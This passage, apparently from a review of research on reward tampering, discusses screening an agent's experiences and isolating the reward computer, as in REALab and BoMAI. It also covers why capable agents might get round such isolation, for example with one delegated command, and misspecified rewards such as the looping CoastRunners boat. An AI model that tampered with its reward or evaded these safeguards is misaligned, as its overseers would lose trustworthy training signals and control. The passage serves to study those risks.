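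If the agent's estimate of a policy's true return is never off by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can provably lower the true return of the resulting copy by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with the other copy. But the bound applies to one comparison at a time, and nothing ensures that $\epsilon$ is small. Even a purely visual change, from one supervisor to ten, made the screening less reliable. Screening also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The tests used small networks in simulated worlds, so they don't show whether the method would work for a large language model.

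### Isolation and the right reward

Putting the reward process out of the agent's reach may seem simpler, and many present systems do this well enough. A laboratory robot often works in a separate area from the computer that calculates its reward, and BoMAI's sealed room is a more elaborate version of this. Training on data collected in advance also gives an agent few chances to interfere, but *REALab* expects real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give the agent more chances.

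Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, since the agents may find a way around most defences. Distance from the reward computer also gives less protection when an agent can issue broad instructions to other programs. A robot that moves one joint at a time needs a long and unlikely sequence of movements to reach the computer, but an agent that can delegate whole projects might need only one command to start tampering with it.

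Removing the incentive to tamper avoids that race between agent and guard, but the designer must still specify what the agent should do. Everitt and colleagues say their designs do not solve this problem. Opryshko and colleagues say their method would miss a case like the boat race CoastRunners. A reward model that has learned to reward hitting targets will also reward an agent that circles forever hitting them. Armstrong's weather machine could likewise fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide without tampering with anything.
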